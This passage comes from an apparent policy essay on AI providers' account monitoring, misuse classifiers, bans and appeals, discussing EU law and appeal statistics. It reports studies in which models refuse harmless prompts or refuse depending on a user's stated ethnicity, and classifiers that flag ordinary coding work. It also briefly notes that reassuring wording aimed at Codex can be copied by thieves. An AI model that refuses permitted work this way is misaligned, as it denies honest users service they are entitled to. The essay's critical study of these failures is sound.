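Ignoring history also burdens people. Suppose that users with unreported passwords in their history make 20 of the 100 harmful login requests and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones, which gives the same 17%. Suppose also that 90 of those 99 honest users can produce the owner's approval, but only 2 of the 20 harmful ones can.

| Policy | Harmful requests stopped | Honest requests refused |
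|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse everyone | 100 | 9,900 |
| Refuse users with that history | 20 | 99 |
| Ask users with that history for the owner's approval | 18 | 9 |

The first two policies treat everybody alike, which harms either the attackers' victims or the honest users. Refusing only users with the suspicious history blocks about five honest requests for each harmful one, compared with 99 under the blanket refusal.

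That is a good reason to use history, but doing so concentrates the burden on a few people. The same 99 people will probably be refused again next month, because their record stays with them. A provider that refused 9,900 customers would hear complaints and look for a remedy, while 99 testers are easy to ignore. They bear this burden so that everyone else can have both access and some protection, and in return the provider owes them an easy way to show that the prediction is wrong in their case. In the last row, providing one removes most of the unfairness and still stops nearly as many harmful requests.

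### Mistakes in 2026

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI handled suspicious activity in its coding tool Codex from February. When a classifier detected signs of risk, the system sent the request to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. After repeated flags, the system could send all of a user's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user got trusted access or the restriction ended.

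Developers complained that they were flagged for ordinary work. One was entering a machine-learning competition, one was improving a video downloader that used his own browser cookies, and another was tidying up a user interface. OpenAI staff thanked the last of them and said the report would help tune the classifier. These cases are self-reported, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people it rerouted by mistake. It acknowledges that its API safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security work, and expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic. That portion could still include much of a security tester's work.

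In June 2026, OpenAI told users that many risky-looking requests in a short time could trigger extra checks on everything they asked GPT-5.6 Sol, including questions unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. New risky activity could extend the checks. By July, that passage was gone from OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, so the company may no longer do this.

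Some errors have nothing to do with a user's conduct. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. According to the updates copied in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), the company announced a full recovery that afternoon, found more affected users in the evening and finished restoring their accounts the next morning.

Appeals didn't necessarily help. In *Account Deactivated*, a forum user called rvarella reported a ban on the same day and an automated rejection of the appeal. OpenAI's support staff suggested appealing again, but the user said the form didn't allow it. Staff then replied that the responsible team had reviewed the account and upheld the ban, and that they could give no further information. The ban may have been correct, but an outsider can't tell, and neither could the user, who wanted to know how to disprove an accusation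 without knowing what it was. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, support staff acknowledged that OpenAI might have processed a user's appeal before rolling out the wider fix.

Meta's mistakes had more public consequences. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation published in July. Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English from Portugal to nearly a million followers, lost their accounts in March over alleged fraud. Meta rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, lost hers over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over her accounts, so she was blamed for a crime committed against her. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees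 on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Those cases are therefore poor evidence about the new tools. But a 13% reduction doesn't show how many mistakes remain, and a lower error rate doesn't help a user whose appeal nobody reads. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review.

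### Refusals that depend on who is asking

People can choose their conduct, which makes it a fairer basis for judgment than age, ethnicity or accent. But models may react to those traits too. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), simulated users introduced themselves to GPT-3.5 and then asked for something it might refuse. Their stated ethnicity was significantly associated with refusal for every type of request tested. The model also seemed to infer users' politics from the American football team they supported. Fans of teams with more conservative followings got a more conservative pattern of refusals (a correlation of 0.42).

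Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara found a larger gap the same year when they attached short biographies to factual questions. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of the questions when the user was a less educated non-native English speaker, and 3.6% when there was no biography.

Those models are now old. A more recent test, *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), compared users who stated their identity with users whose dialect implied it. On 706 prompts, Google's Gemma 3 12B refused significantly more often for some stated racial groups than for others. It refused far less when dialect implied the identity. The researchers selected prompts that the model sometimes answered and sometimes refused, so the result shows that a stated identity can change a borderline decision, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

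Other studies vary the group a request mentions rather than who is asking. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the frequency and length of models' refusals differed between groups. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people and 11.5% of those that referred to Latino people. Mentioning a group can also reveal who is asking, as in "Judaism is my heritage and my identity," one of the harmless statements that a Llama model refused.

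All this research tests how a model replies to a prompt. No published audit appears to have tested whether account-level monitors flag some groups of honest users more than others, although counting flags over time would magnify any difference. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of sessions for one group and 2% for another, and the provider restricts anyone with three flags. After 100 independent sessions, 8% of honest users in the first group and 32% in the second would have reached the limit, so a twofold difference in flags per session would become a fourfold difference in restrictions.

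A provider could test its monitor for bias by giving it pairs of account histories that describe identical conduct by people with different nationalities or dialects.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

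The EU Court of Justice applied this to scoring in December 2023. A lender had rejected a loan applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

By the same reasoning, an AI company that sent a risk score to a competitor could be responsible for the ban that followed. It would have a better defence if the competitor investigated for itself, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan marketer.

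Article 22 still leaves large gaps for users of AI systems. It protects individuals, so a security firm can't invoke it for a company account. A refusal to check one password probably isn't significant enough for the article to apply. Losing an account that a freelancer needs for work might be significant enough, although the EU's highest court doesn't appear to have ruled on such a case.

A company can also avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, provided that person's involvement is real. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled for Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for suspected fraud, because it found the human involvement little more than symbolic. This is a serious issue for AI companies because they ban so many accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day.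 Spending ten minutes on each would take more than 10,000 hours a day, so either software must have decided most of them or people must have approved them in bulk.

People are also entitled to an explanation of automated decisions. In a 2025 case, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to know which procedure and principles the credit-checking company had actually applied to her data. If a company claims that this would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

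The Digital Services Act is more specific. When a service that stores material for users suspends an account over illegal or forbidden content, it must tell the user the facts and rule it relied on, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge the decision. All but the smallest online platforms must also accept complaints for at least six months and can't leave the outcome to software alone. Users can then take the dispute to a certified independent body, though its decision isn't binding. Hanson, in Portugal, should therefore have had another option after Meta told her she had none.

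These duties apply only partly to AI assistants. Like the rule on repeat offenders, the duty to handle complaints covers only online platforms, so it probably doesn't apply to private chats. The duty to give reasons applies to services that store users' material, and it is less clear whether a chatbot that saves conversations counts as one. Anthropic files reports under the Act for "certain features" of Claude.ai, and its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that it takes action against accounts that break the rules. If an AI provider wrongly bans a European penetration tester, the tester can't count on the protection that a wrongly banned Instagram user has.

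### What a fair process needs

The law sets a minimum, and AI providers could promise more. Users need to know that the provider has restricted them and why, and to have a reviewer who can change the decision. They also need a way to prove they had permission, full restoration if the restriction was a mistake, and a date when the provider will stop holding the record against them.

The published procedures cover some of this. The table draws on Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, OpenAI's help page about deactivated accounts, and OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account*.

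| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Appealing a ban | A form that users reach by logging in to the banned account | A link in the ban email, or a public form |
| Contesting a warning | By email | Through a link in the warning email |
| Restrictions on an organisation | Members can request a review | API limits on cyber models last 7 days, and support can lift them sooner |
| Getting data after a ban | Export from the account, with limits for some violations | Request through a privacy portal |
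| Deadline for a decision | None given | None given |

Anthropic's appeal form may not help the victim of a stolen account if the thief has changed the login details. OpenAI handles this better, since it asks appellants when they think someone else got into the account and which charges they don't recognise. The lack of a deadline for deciding appeals matters most to people with urgent work, because a freelancer with a two-week contract gains little from winning an appeal after three weeks.

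Giving reasons is harder, because an explanation can teach a criminal how to avoid the next flag. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer complains that a warning from OpenAI identified neither the prompt nor the rule at issue. A provider could name the rule, the dates, the kind of activity and the evidence that would resolve the matter, without revealing its detection signals and thresholds. For example, it could safely tell any user, "We need the owner's approval for the servers you tested on 3 June," because a criminal can't easily get that approval. Telling users they were flagged for checking more than 50 passwords would show a criminal how to stay under the threshold.

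OpenAI already gives users a specific reason when they lose approval over something harmless. *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* says their notice will show which requirement they no longer meet, such as having a hardware security key, and how to fix it. When a request involves suspected misuse, OpenAI instead advises users to focus on a defensive outcome and leave out unnecessary exploit details. Vaughan recommends adding a note telling Codex that the project has no offensive purpose. But thieves can read the same advice and copy the wording.

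A human reviewer can correct a misunderstanding, such as a flag on someone's interface work. The reviewer should see the conversation but not how confident the software was. Even a careful reviewer, though, can't tell from the conversation whether a server's owner agreed to a test. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a developer says that OpenAI banned the team's account in June 2026 and rejected its appeal, although the team had only scanned its own app. If that is true, proof that the team controlled the app's server could have helped, when rereading the same prompts might not have.

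Users need a safe way to submit such proof. OpenAI asks people who report a mistaken block to send a brief, redacted description without proprietary or sensitive data. That protects clients, but testing contracts are usually confidential, so the user may be unable to send the best evidence. With the client's consent, the provider could ask the server's owner a single yes-or-no question.

After the June suspensions, OpenAI restored access and contacted users about their subscriptions and credits. A provider that overturns a ban should also delete the flags that led to it, lift restrictions on linked accounts and correct anything it told other companies. Otherwise the next automated review will rely on the same mistaken information.

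Ending a restriction on a set date is fair to people who have changed, but others can plan around the date, as they can with expiring strikes. One compromise is to promise a review after, say, six months, whose outcome depends on how serious the violation was and what the user has done since. A proven attack could justify a permanent ban, but an unconfirmed suspicion should lapse unless new evidence supports it.

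### How often appeals succeed

Anthropic publishes enough data to show how often it reverses its own decisions. Its *Platform Security* (2025) gives the 2024 figures, and its subsequent reports give the later ones.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
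| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In early 2026 Anthropic banned about eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months, and overturned about 25 times as many bans. It may have made more mistakes as it banned more people. It may also have reviewed appeals more generously, or started banning kinds of users who are more likely to have good grounds for appeal.

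The reversals amount to about 0.4% of all bans, but the true share of mistakes could be far higher or somewhat lower. Only 3% to 4% of banned users appeal. Operators of account farms have little reason to, but some honest people surely give up too. If Anthropic was wrong about 1% of the 11 million accounts whose holders didn't appeal, that would add 110,000 mistakes to the 42,000 it corrected. Some reversals may also be second chances for people who did break the rules. Anthropic could get a better estimate by having staff investigate a random sample of all bans, appealed or not.

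The figures also combine bans made for all reasons, so we can't tell from them how penetration testers fare compared with people in unsupported countries. OpenAI doesn't appear to publish comparable totals.

Careful review of appeals looks feasible. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in early 2026. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 370 hours of work a day, compared with more than 10,000 hours for reviewing every ban. Complicated security cases would need much longer, but they are probably a small minority.

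### When the evidence is gone

Privacy rules encourage companies to delete the evidence that an appeal depends on. Deletion can remove proof of a guilty user's misuse or context that would help an innocent user. Anthropic lets all banned users delete their accounts, and someone who does so in anger may destroy the conversations that would have cleared them. They can export their data first, but Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation, so people facing the most serious accusations could have the least evidence for their appeals.

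Article 18 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company to keep data it no longer needs if they need it for a legal claim. This right covers only legal claims, but a provider could offer the same for ordinary appeals by asking every banned user whether to preserve the evidence, and using the preserved copy only for the appeal.

If the provider deletes the evidence on its own schedule and keeps only a score, it should stop using the score to justify a ban, because it chose to delete the evidence. This rule shouldn't apply when users delete the evidence themselves, because a criminal could then get an account back by deleting it.
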